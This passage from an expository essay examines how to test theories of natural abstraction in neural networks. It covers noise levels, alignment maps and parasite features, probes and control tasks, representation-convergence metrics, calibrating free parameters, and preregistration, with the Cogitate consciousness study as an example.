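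Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, write that how to estimate mutual information is still debated. They repeated the original experiment with five activation functions, and the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. They propose a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination, as two fair bits do about their xor. This measure showed compression for all five.

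This changes what "compression" means, so it doesn't support the original claim about information in the layers. Westphal and colleagues present the more consistent compression as an advantage of their measure, but if it is a reason to adopt the measure, it can't also be evidence for the theory. As separate evidence, they report that a related measure of synergy had a correlation of −0.79 with the gap between training and test performance across image-recognition networks of different depths. They kept using bins because the alternatives were too slow to run throughout training, and they aimed to track trends instead of exact values.

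By late 2025, researchers had largely explained why the early experiments gave conflicting results, but they had not agreed on a measure. Both sides could reproduce the original curves. They disagreed about whether the blur that produced those curves had anything to do with how the networks worked.

### Candidates for a natural noise level

The choice of noise level would be harmless if the world or the learner determined it. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth why anything in a deterministic world should be uncertain. Wentworth's answers suggest several possible sources of uncertainty.

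One candidate for the noise level is the precision of the learner's senses. Nobody can see whether a billiard ball is a nanometre to the left, so many states of the table look the same to a person. An experimenter can measure this precision without looking at which abstractions the learner forms. But it varies between learners, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to cover learners with different senses. It is also unhelpful for many neural networks, which receive their inputs as exact numbers. A commenter on *a primer on chaos* called a claim about the limits of prediction "a little vacuous without knowing how much sensor error you have".

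Chaos makes the exact precision less important. Heninger (2023) calculates that in pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces. Aiming a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces. The choice between these precisions therefore hardly matters for a forecast 50 bounces ahead.

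The weakness of this answer is that it replaces the noise level with another free parameter, the length of the forecast. Even an ordinary measurement is precise enough to predict a lot two bounces ahead. Chaos also loses information only by amplifying an initial error, so a deterministic chaotic system loses none if that error is exactly zero.

Something similar holds for systems made of bits. According to *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, if a random yes-or-no function has a million inputs, not knowing 50 of them removes nearly all information about its output. In a large random system, it therefore makes almost no difference whether 50 or 5,000 inputs are unknown. But synthetic worlds are often small, and the exact amount of noise matters a great deal when only one or two inputs are unknown. With one unknown input, the known inputs still provide half a bit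 about the output on average, and with two they provide 0.22 bits.

Wentworth also argued that an observer is too small to record the rest of the universe. Its size limits how much it can store, which is close to what β does. The limit is severe for a person observing the universe, but it may exclude nothing for a network learning a small synthetic world. Three neurons at ordinary single precision can store 96 bits, eight times as much as the patterns in the compression experiments contained.

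The learner's own randomness seems the most promising source of the noise level, because it affects what the learner can use. Some networks have noisy or coarsely rounded activity, and researchers can measure the noise level in these directly. But most trained networks are deterministic in use, so their noise level is practically zero, and under the theory the abstraction again keeps everything. Randomness in training doesn't help, because although it makes the weights differ between training runs, each trained network still always responds the same way to the same input.

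An experimenter can add noise to the network, as Goldfeld and colleagues did, but then has to choose how much. They suggest choosing the level at which the network performs best on new data. In their test on handwritten digits, the network averaged 50 errors without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. An experimenter could use these results to rule out the highest levels, but not to choose between 0 and 0.1. Goldfeld and colleagues sometimes used more noise than was best for performance, because estimating the information accurately at low noise requires many more samples.

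In a synthetic world, the experimenter can add the noise, like the stray words in the toy world, so nobody has to argue that its level is natural. The penalty for keeping information must still come from the theory. Without that penalty, a theory of exact sufficiency predicts that a learner will keep *F* even when *F* provides only 0.0008 bits.

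## Choices made when a trained network is compared with a theory

Suppose a researcher has fixed the noise level, the penalty and every other parameter, and the theory predicts that a network will use the topic of the toy world. The network's activity is a long list of unlabelled numbers, so the researcher still has to find the topic in it. This requires a function that extracts the topic, a classifier that predicts it from the activity, or a score for how closely two networks agree. Each method involves choices that can change whether the prediction succeeds or fails.

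### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network works like a simpler algorithm. The network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. For the toy world, the algorithm might infer the topic from the words so far, then predict one of that topic's words.

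Researchers usually make the change with an interchange intervention. They run the network on "cat dog" and on "saw hammer", take the part of the second run's activity that supposedly holds the topic, copy it into the first run, and let the first run continue. If that part holds the topic, the network should now predict a tool. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

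Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so there may be no single neuron to copy. An alignment map rewrites the activity in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher swaps those coordinates and applies the map in reverse to return to ordinary activity. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. This training rewards a map for producing those answers even if the network has no such variable.

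Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
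- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Since the activity identifies the input, a map can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable and put the result in one coordinate. After a swap, the reverse map can produce a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm would give. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to pass the information along.

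The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. In their first task, a small network received four vectors and had to judge whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that computes the two comparisons separately fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. The choice of map therefore determines whether a researcher would conclude that the comparisons are harder to find in the third layer than in the others.

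They then applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% on the same task. In the second task, Pythia language models had to supply the right name to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do this. But a non-linear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, and it matched the two smallest models less well after training than before.

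Training didn't always find a map. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the flexible one was too small. In the sentence task, the maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new names is therefore useful for detecting maps that have memorised the training names.

### Restricting the map

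The obvious reply, allowing only simple maps, has to rest on a belief about how networks store information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a reversible change of coordinates carries an abstraction of one model over to the rewritten model, so the mathematics of causal abstraction gives no reason for the restriction.

Linear maps are the usual choice, and the Pythia results give them some support. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start of training. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found the linear result intuitively appealing but couldn't justify it formally.

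A linear map may also miss variables that a network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way. It reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. It also reports that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

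That worry was justified. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one variable. Suppose one coordinate records the gender of a sentence's subject, as −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and has no effect on the next word. Another coordinate controls the verb, with −1 giving "is" and 1 giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so the activity is (−3, −1) for "man" and (3, −1) for "woman". Now suppose the map's first coordinate runs along the diagonal between the two directions. Copying the value of that coordinate from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence moves the activity to (0, 2), and the network switches from "is" to "are". The network then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which it never does in normal use.

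Sutter and colleagues found this spurious rule in the language model Pythia-1b. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates, which makes it barely more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use. Rotations alone had some effect on the verb but could not match the rule consistently. In principle, rotations can still produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions.

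A second experiment tested whether Llama 3.1 8B carries when it adds, as researchers had considered plausible. People adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with its value from 18 plus 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues could not find such a variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly more flexible map. When they deleted the two dimensions found with that map, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is good evidence that the model was not using those dimensions to carry, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. A theory that predicted a carry variable would therefore fail with rotations but pass, probably spuriously, with the more flexible map.

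The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, a condition that Sutter and colleagues left partly informal. This is less of a problem in a synthetic world, where the experimenter knows which planted variables are unrelated. The experimenter can also try to fit the same type of map to a rule that the world doesn't contain. If this works, the map's success with the real rule means little.

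Another check, which requires no alignment map, is to change the input. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes image networks that made no errors on new images of the kind they had trained on. When the researchers changed one property of an image at a time, the networks disagreed with the intended rule, which was based on shape, in half the cases. The networks had learned to use colour. Such a test can show which input properties a network responds to, but not where it stores them.

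The class of descriptions also matters in theory. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, which are machines with hidden states that respond to a sequence of actions. Some ordinary transducers behave identically even though no approximate map can match up their hidden states. For linear transducers, whose states are vectors, the smallest machines with nearly the same behaviour usually have nearly the same structure. Someone who wants to show that learners converge could therefore choose the linear class to get that result, so the choice needs a separate justification, such as evidence that networks work linearly.

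### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a simpler tool than an alignment map. It is a small classifier trained to predict a variable from a network's activity, without changing that activity. If it succeeds, the activity contains information about the variable, but the network may not use that information.

Much of a probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns rather than from what the network represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could memorise that "walk" is a verb even if the network represented no grammar. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy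 on this control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes made from small neural networks, but more selective.

The toy world shows why a control is necessary. Its four words can be divided into two pairs in three ways, and the topic is only one of them. If a network merely gives each word its own direction, a linear probe can read all three divisions perfectly, including "cat" and "hammer" against "dog" and "saw", so its selectivity is zero. Kirchner's perfect score for the topic is therefore weak evidence by itself. In the tidy version of the world, a single word reveals the topic, so a probe could probably get the same score on a network that has learned nothing but still keeps the words apart.

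Low selectivity doesn't show that the variable is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reads out a variable by giving a language model a learned prompt. The method was 74.48% accurate on randomly assigned parts of speech, less than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The problem is probably that a word's random label is still a function of the word, so any network that records the word's identity also holds the information needed for the control task.

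More recent work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activity from a model's written reasoning into a run where it answered directly, and trained probes to predict when this would rescue the answer. Activity from early in the reasoning rescued the answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave every position its own random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had found something beyond position. Assigning a random label to each word would have been a poor control here, because the possible shortcut was position rather than the words themselves.

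### Measuring whether networks agree

The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that different networks will resemble each other, which researchers can test without naming any particular variable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

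"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" drew much of its evidence from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, the test took the ten other images nearest to it according to a vision network, and the ten other captions nearest to its caption according to a language network. If two of those captions belonged to any of those ten images, the score was 0.2. The average over all images, called the mutual nearest-neighbour score, was higher for more capable language models.

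The score for a pair of networks depends on the number of neighbours and the size of the sample. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept ten neighbours but increased the sample to 15 million, the score for one pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With a sample of a million, the advantage of more capable language models also disappeared. Both the score and the advantage held up when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the sample.

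Agreement between vision and language networks dropped in the larger samples because the size of the sample changes what counts as similar. The ten pictures nearest to a picture of a car may be other cars when chosen from 1,024 pictures, but cars of the same model or in the same pose when chosen from 15 million. A language network and a vision network can agree about the first kind of similarity and disagree about the second. Using more data does not by itself explain the drop, because pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger samples. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

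*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines a different problem with some measures, which give even unrelated networks a positive score. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of samples. The score it gives unrelated networks rises with the number of dimensions in them. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Larger networks can therefore appear to agree more even if they don't.

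To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They then rescaled the real score so that it counts as zero unless it beats 95% of the shuffled scores. If 95% of the shuffled scores fall below 0.3, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.29. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They proposed that networks converge only on which things are close to each other.

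But this result depends on the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated the rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models, before and after calibrating the best match:

| Model family | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

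The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures come from only three model sizes each, so they are weak evidence about those families, but they show how much the correction can change a result. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of each network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families.

Data preparation mattered even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activity before scaling it. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the nearest-neighbour score. The trend therefore reversed even for the measure that had survived one correction, after a change that many readers would consider a technical detail.

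The comparison can also involve a tolerance much like the one for natural latents. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave less credit for a shared neighbour if its distance differed between the two networks. A neighbour whose distance differs by 10% keeps 91% of its credit when the tolerance is 1, but less than 0.01% when the tolerance is 0.01. As they tightened the tolerance, the trend towards agreement in more capable models flattened out.

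You and colleagues also argued that agreement between networks extends beyond close neighbours, because the shortest trees connecting all the samples share many links across networks. Shi and colleagues replied that about 88% of those shared links join a sample to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the local result.

The best-supported claim is that vision and language networks group things into similar broad categories. This is notable because the networks learned from different kinds of data, but it is much weaker than the claim that they converge on one model of reality. Whether their overall geometry also converges remains open. If a theory predicts only "shared representations", its supporters could count the coarse agreement as a success or blame the measure when finer agreement is missing, so the theory needs to specify how fine the agreement should be.

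### What to declare before measuring

A researcher who uses an alignment map should declare the class of maps, the layer and the number of coordinates to swap. For example, the map could be a rotation of the second layer's activity that puts the topic in one coordinate. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, accuracy rose with both the size of the map and the number of swapped coordinates.

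The map also needs a fixed budget of training examples, steps and restarts. Otherwise, a researcher who gets a low accuracy can keep training until it rises. Two methods being compared should have the same budget, as they do in the tests in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026). The declaration should say whether the result will be the average over restarts or the best one, since picking the best of ten runs raises the score just as picking the best pair of layers does.

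The same map, with the same budget, should then be tested on an untrained copy of the network. If accuracy is 95% on the trained network and 55% on the untrained one, training probably caused the difference. If it is 95% on both, the result is not evidence of what the network learned. A probe also needs this baseline, along with a control task that matches its most likely shortcut.

For a similarity measure, the constants are the sample size, the number of neighbours, the layers, how the data are prepared, the correction for chance and any tolerance for distances. Setting the number of neighbours at 1% of the sample, as *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) does, makes scores from different sample sizes easier to compare. But it limits the test to coarse agreement, so testing a theory that predicts agreement on fine details requires a smaller percentage.

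## Fixing a parameter in advance and registering the prediction

Declaring the alignment map or the similarity measure fixes the measurement, but the theory's own parameter still needs a value. A researcher can handle the parameter in five ways: derive its value from a principle, calibrate it on some worlds and test it on others, average the predictions over many values, claim only what holds for every value in a stated range, or restate the theory so that it no longer has the parameter.

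### Deriving the value from a principle

A researcher can derive the tolerance, ε, from Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee that one learner's latent leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about another's. Suppose the researcher calls a latent natural only if the guarantee leaves at most half of its information uncertain. The topic in the toy world has 1 bit, so ε can be at most a sixth of a bit. The theory then predicts that a network will use the topic if less than about 2.5% of the words are stray and will ignore it otherwise. The researcher can calculate this threshold before training any network, so the results can't influence it.

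But the researcher chose the "half". Someone who wants the guarantee to cover 90% of the topic gets a limit of about 0.35% stray words. The topic also has no mediation error in this world, so a third researcher might drop that part of the bound, which raises the first limit from 2.5% to 4.2%. A derivation often just replaces the choice of a parameter with earlier choices like these. It helps most when the rival theorists accept the principle before anyone has worked out the number. The principle may also be wrong, since a theorem about which latents translate between ideal agents doesn't imply that training a network will find them.

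### Calibrating on some worlds and predicting others

In calibration, the researcher fits the parameter to results from some worlds, fixes it, and predicts the results in others. If a network uses the topic at 10% stray words and ignores it at 12%, the tolerance must be between 0.47 and 0.53 bits. The researcher can test that range in every later world.

Research on in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights, provides a detailed example. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of tasks in three settings: urn draws, linear regression and classification. In the urn setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the network had to predict the next ball from a series of draws. Two strategies work well here. The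 network can memorise the training urns and work out which of them the draws probably came from, or it can generalise by estimating the mix from the draws alone, which also works for new urns.

The theory treats training as a contest between the two strategies. The log odds in favour of memorising are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

Here *N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising strategies. The first term grows during training as evidence for memorising builds up. The second is a fixed penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, which is larger when there are more urns to remember. The weight on memorising is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the theory predicts that the network's output will be the weighted average of the two strategies' outputs.

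The theory has three free parameters: α controls how quickly the returns from further training diminish, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the scale of the evidence. The theory also needs a description language. Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each strategy's Python code and data with four standard programs and used the smallest result. They left out the library code that both strategies share, and acknowledge that some of those library operations may be easier for a transformer than others.

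For each map of a network's behaviour, they trained 11 networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and recorded their outputs at many points in training. They fitted the three parameters to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and held back the other 20%. An earlier method fitted a separate weight to every combination, which would have required more than 900 weights for many of the maps.

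Wurgaft and colleagues report almost perfect predictions for both the fitted and the held-back combinations. They repeated the analysis for 72 maps with different network widths, input lengths and task dimensions. On average, the theory explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs in linear regression, matched 92% of their answers in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs in the urn setting. They also measured how close each network's behaviour was to each strategy. This measure, which they had not used to fit the theory, had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the predicted weight on memorising in all three settings.

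The formula also gave new predictions. Setting η to zero gives the time at which a network should switch from generalising to memorising:

N\* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

The switching time should grow superlinearly with the number of tasks. To check this in the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network on 256 urns for 2 million steps and another on 512 urns for 10 million. Networks with fewer urns were trained for 100,000 steps. The switching time did grow superlinearly, but the last two points deviated from the predicted curve. They attributed this to their schedule for lowering the learning rate, whose effect seemed to fade during long runs.

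This is much stronger evidence than a fit with a new parameter value for every result, but the calibration has limits. The held-back combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them was mostly interpolation. The researchers also refitted the parameters for each setting and found that β fell as the networks got wider, so a value fixed on narrow networks would give wrong predictions for wide ones. Finally, the theory doesn't apply at the very start of training, so they heuristically chose a cutoff for when it begins to apply, and made it stricter for linear regression after finding that the setting needed it.

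Calibration can fail because the fitted value may hold only for the worlds and learners used to fit it. This would be a serious problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which covers a broad class of learners. A harder test would be to fit the rate at which β falls with width, then register a prediction for a width at which nobody has yet trained a learner.

### Predicting without a single value

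If there is no good way to choose one value, a researcher can state a prior (a probability for each possible value) and average the predictions. Suppose the tolerance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. At 10% stray words, the topic's error is 0.47 bits, and the theory predicts that a network will use the topic if its tolerance is above that, which has a 53% chance. At 25% stray words, the chance is 19%.

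These predictions depend on the prior. If the probability were instead spread evenly over the logarithm of the tolerance, from 0.01 bits to 1 bit, the two chances would be 16% and 5%. If the theory uses one tolerance for all worlds, however, the first result narrows the disagreement between the priors. Once a network has used the topic at 10%, the chance that it will also do so at 25% is 36% under the first prior and 28% under the second. Averaging fails when the prior is so wide that every result has a fair chance under the theory. As the marginal-likelihood calculation showed, a correct prediction then adds little support for the theory.

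A more cautious researcher makes only the predictions that hold for every value in a range. If the tolerance is between 0.1 and 0.5 bits, the theory predicts that a network will use the topic when fewer than 1.3% of words are stray and ignore it when more than 11% are. It makes no prediction between these limits. The researcher doesn't have to defend an exact value, and a failed prediction refutes the theory for the whole range. But rival theories may differ only between the limits. They may all predict that a network will use the topic when almost no words are stray and ignore it when nearly half are.

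The last option is to find a prediction that doesn't depend on the parameter. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, γ scales every switching time by the same factor, so it cancels when one time is divided by another. The theory can therefore predict how many times longer a network will take to switch with 128 urns than with 64 without a value for γ, though it still needs values for α and β. In the toy world, a network that ignores the topic at 10% stray words should also ignore it at 25%, whatever the tolerance.

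After such a restatement, the prediction may be too weak to separate the theory from its rivals. A simplicity theory and a theory of sufficient information also predict less use of the topic as stray words increase, the first because the topic then saves fewer bits and the second because it then reveals less about later words. The free parameter can also return in another form. Condensation avoids the choice of a programming language, but Kirchner still had to decide how much weight each question should get.

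A researcher can combine these methods, for example by deriving the noise level, calibrating the penalty for storing information, and claiming only predictions that hold across the remaining uncertainty. But none of them prevents a researcher from trying all five and reporting the one that worked.

### Preregistration and its effects

Preregistration makes such a switch visible. Before collecting data, the researchers publish a dated plan with their hypotheses, predictions, methods and analysis. They can still explore the data in other ways afterwards, as *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out, but readers can tell which analyses came from the plan. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal decides before anyone knows the results whether to publish the study.

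In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in the paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They suggest this may be because registered reports suffer less from publication bias, inflated rates of false positives, or both. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, so part of the difference could come from the kinds of hypothesis researchers choose to submit as registered reports.

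Ordinary preregistration, where no journal commits in advance to publishing the study, seems to have a smaller effect. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024 and found that 10% were preregistered. Among studies with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of those that were preregistered and 56% of those that were not. Of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered either no hypothesis or a different one. A registration does little good if nobody compares it with the paper. Bennett and colleagues had preregistered their own study, predicting that 15–25% of the articles would be preregistered, and reported that this prediction failed.

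The pattern is similar in research that links brain measurements to psychological traits. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies and found that only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of those 26, 81% reported a significant effect, compared with 97% of the rest. None of the 515 reported a blind analysis, in which analysts settle their methods before seeing the true labels.

Machine learning has less experience with registration. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 at which reviewers judged proposals before the experiments took place. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman and colleagues then adapted the idea to models that make predictions from data. Their two-phase protocol targets leakage, where information from the test data gets into the model's training, and decisions that depend on the data. Both make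 a model's performance look better than it is.

Registration alone doesn't make a prediction risky. According to *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research*, researchers who register predictions usually specify just the direction of an effect, such as "group A will score higher", and only sometimes its relative size. Meehl's complaint about psychology applies equally to registered directional predictions.

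### A registered test of two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two rival theories of consciousness and researchers who supported neither. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness is the ability of a network to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find such networks mainly at the back of the brain.

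*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the predictions the two sides agreed on, the criteria for passing or failing, and what each outcome would mean. It was published in February 2023, before any of the results were public. The theories' terms had been too vague to test. For example, nobody had defined exactly which regions belonged to the "posterior hot zone", so the theorists had to supply detailed lists, which the consortium approved in June 2022.

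*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded blood flow in 120 people with fMRI, magnetic fields in 102 with MEG, and electrical activity in 34 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The theories' supporters took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For fMRI and MEG, the analysts used a third of the data to refine their methods, added the refined methods to the registration, and ran them on the other two-thirds. There were too few electrode recordings to split this way.

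| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what the person sees? | Best at the back, with nothing gained by adding the front | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both areas, orientation clearly only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A short burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Sustained activity in some electrodes at the back, but no second burst at the front |
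| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither pattern, by the registered measure |

The most serious failure for the workspace theory was that the predicted second burst of activity, or "ignition", did not appear in the prefrontal cortex when an image ended. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed bursts at both the start and the end. Weak signals are unlikely to explain this, because many of the same electrodes responded when the image appeared, and the same analysis found the two-burst pattern in 10 electrodes in visual areas. The prefrontal cortex also showed little or no sign of which way a face was turned, although the participants could plainly see it.

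Integrated information theory did worst on synchrony. Areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised while people looked at an image, although the theory holds that a network's connections partly determine the experience. The theory passed the test on duration, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked how long the image lasted, and information about orientation faded after half a second.

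The result also depended on the choice of measure. Neither theory passed on the registered measure of synchrony, which compared the timing of brain waves. An exploratory measure based on signal strength showed brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas in the time window that the workspace theory had predicted. Without a registration, the paper could have reported only the exploratory measure.

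Both sides published replies with the results. Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, replying for integrated information theory, counted the first two predictions as successes and accepted that the data did not support the third. They thought this was quite possibly because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysis had departed from the registered plan, which was to include only electrodes that were active in all three time windows, by accepting activity in any one of them. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed the rule because there were so few electrodes, and they report similar results when they included only active ones.

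Stanislas Dehaene, arguing for the workspace theory, emphasised the burst at the start of each image. It lasted about 200 milliseconds, contained information about what the person saw, and occurred even when the image was irrelevant to the task. He pointed out that the workspace theory had predicted this and integrated information theory had not. He still presented ignition as a key prediction of the theory in a lecture the following year, *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience* (Dehaene, 2026).

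The consortium declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. It followed Lakatos in treating the failed predictions as more informative than the successful ones, many of which other theories share. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 commentary, argues that the result reveals more about weaknesses in the measurements than in the theories. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe a further test, now under way, on monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from many more places in the brain.

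The theorists still disagreed after the results, but the public registration makes it easy to see which of their explanations came afterward. They had the most room to reinterpret the results where the registration was incomplete. The registered predictions were about where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the mathematics at its core, so theorists can change the location and keep the theory. Ferrante and colleagues add that the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results from different predictions and instruments.

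An experiment on abstraction can do better on both counts. In a synthetic world, the researcher knows every probability and so can calculate what a theory's mathematics implies. The researcher can also register the rule for combining results.

### Private runs and exploration

A registration is less convincing when experiments are quick and easy to run. A study of 256 people is hard to repeat in secret, but a small transformer can train in minutes. Suppose a false theory has a 5% chance of passing in each world family. A researcher who privately tries 20 families has a 64% chance of finding at least one where the theory passes, and can then register that result as a prediction.

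Researchers can state in the registration that the random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the sample of data it sees, will come from a lottery draw on a later date. This simple precaution prevents them from picking a lucky run. But if a network used the topic in all ten private runs, it will almost certainly use it in the eleventh, whatever the seed, so fresh seeds don't make the prediction much riskier.

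The worlds themselves therefore need to be new. Each theorist can register a program that takes a world's probabilities and returns a prediction. An outside party then draws worlds at random from the registered family, trains the networks and measures them. Theorists can still use private runs to improve their programs, but they can't learn from those runs which worlds will be drawn. The outside party can also blind the analysis by giving the analysts the trained networks without telling them which world each was trained on.

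The theorist could still tune the program on hundreds of private worlds from the same family. If the theory then succeeds, this may only show that the program can fill gaps between the worlds it was tuned on, as with the held-back combinations in the study of in-context learning. The outside party could wait to reveal the family until the programs are submitted, but it would have to choose a family to which all the theories apply.

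Others object that registration comes too early for a young theory. Wentworth's handwritten-digit experiments were meant to help find the right theory, and a strict plan would have got in the way. But researchers can leave exploratory work unregistered, using one family of worlds to develop the theory and set its parameters, and a different family to test it. The fMRI and MEG analysts in the Cogitate experiment did something similar with their first third of the data. Synthetic data make the separation easier because researchers can generate as many new worlds as they need.

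How different the second family should be is a matter of judgement. If it has the same topics with different words, success is nearly guaranteed. If it replaces text with moving particles, a failure might mean only that the calibrated value doesn't carry over. The researcher should say in advance which values ought to carry over and which will need recalibrating. The more values the researcher expects to carry over, the more likely the prediction is to fail, and the more credit the theory deserves if it succeeds.

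### What a registration should contain

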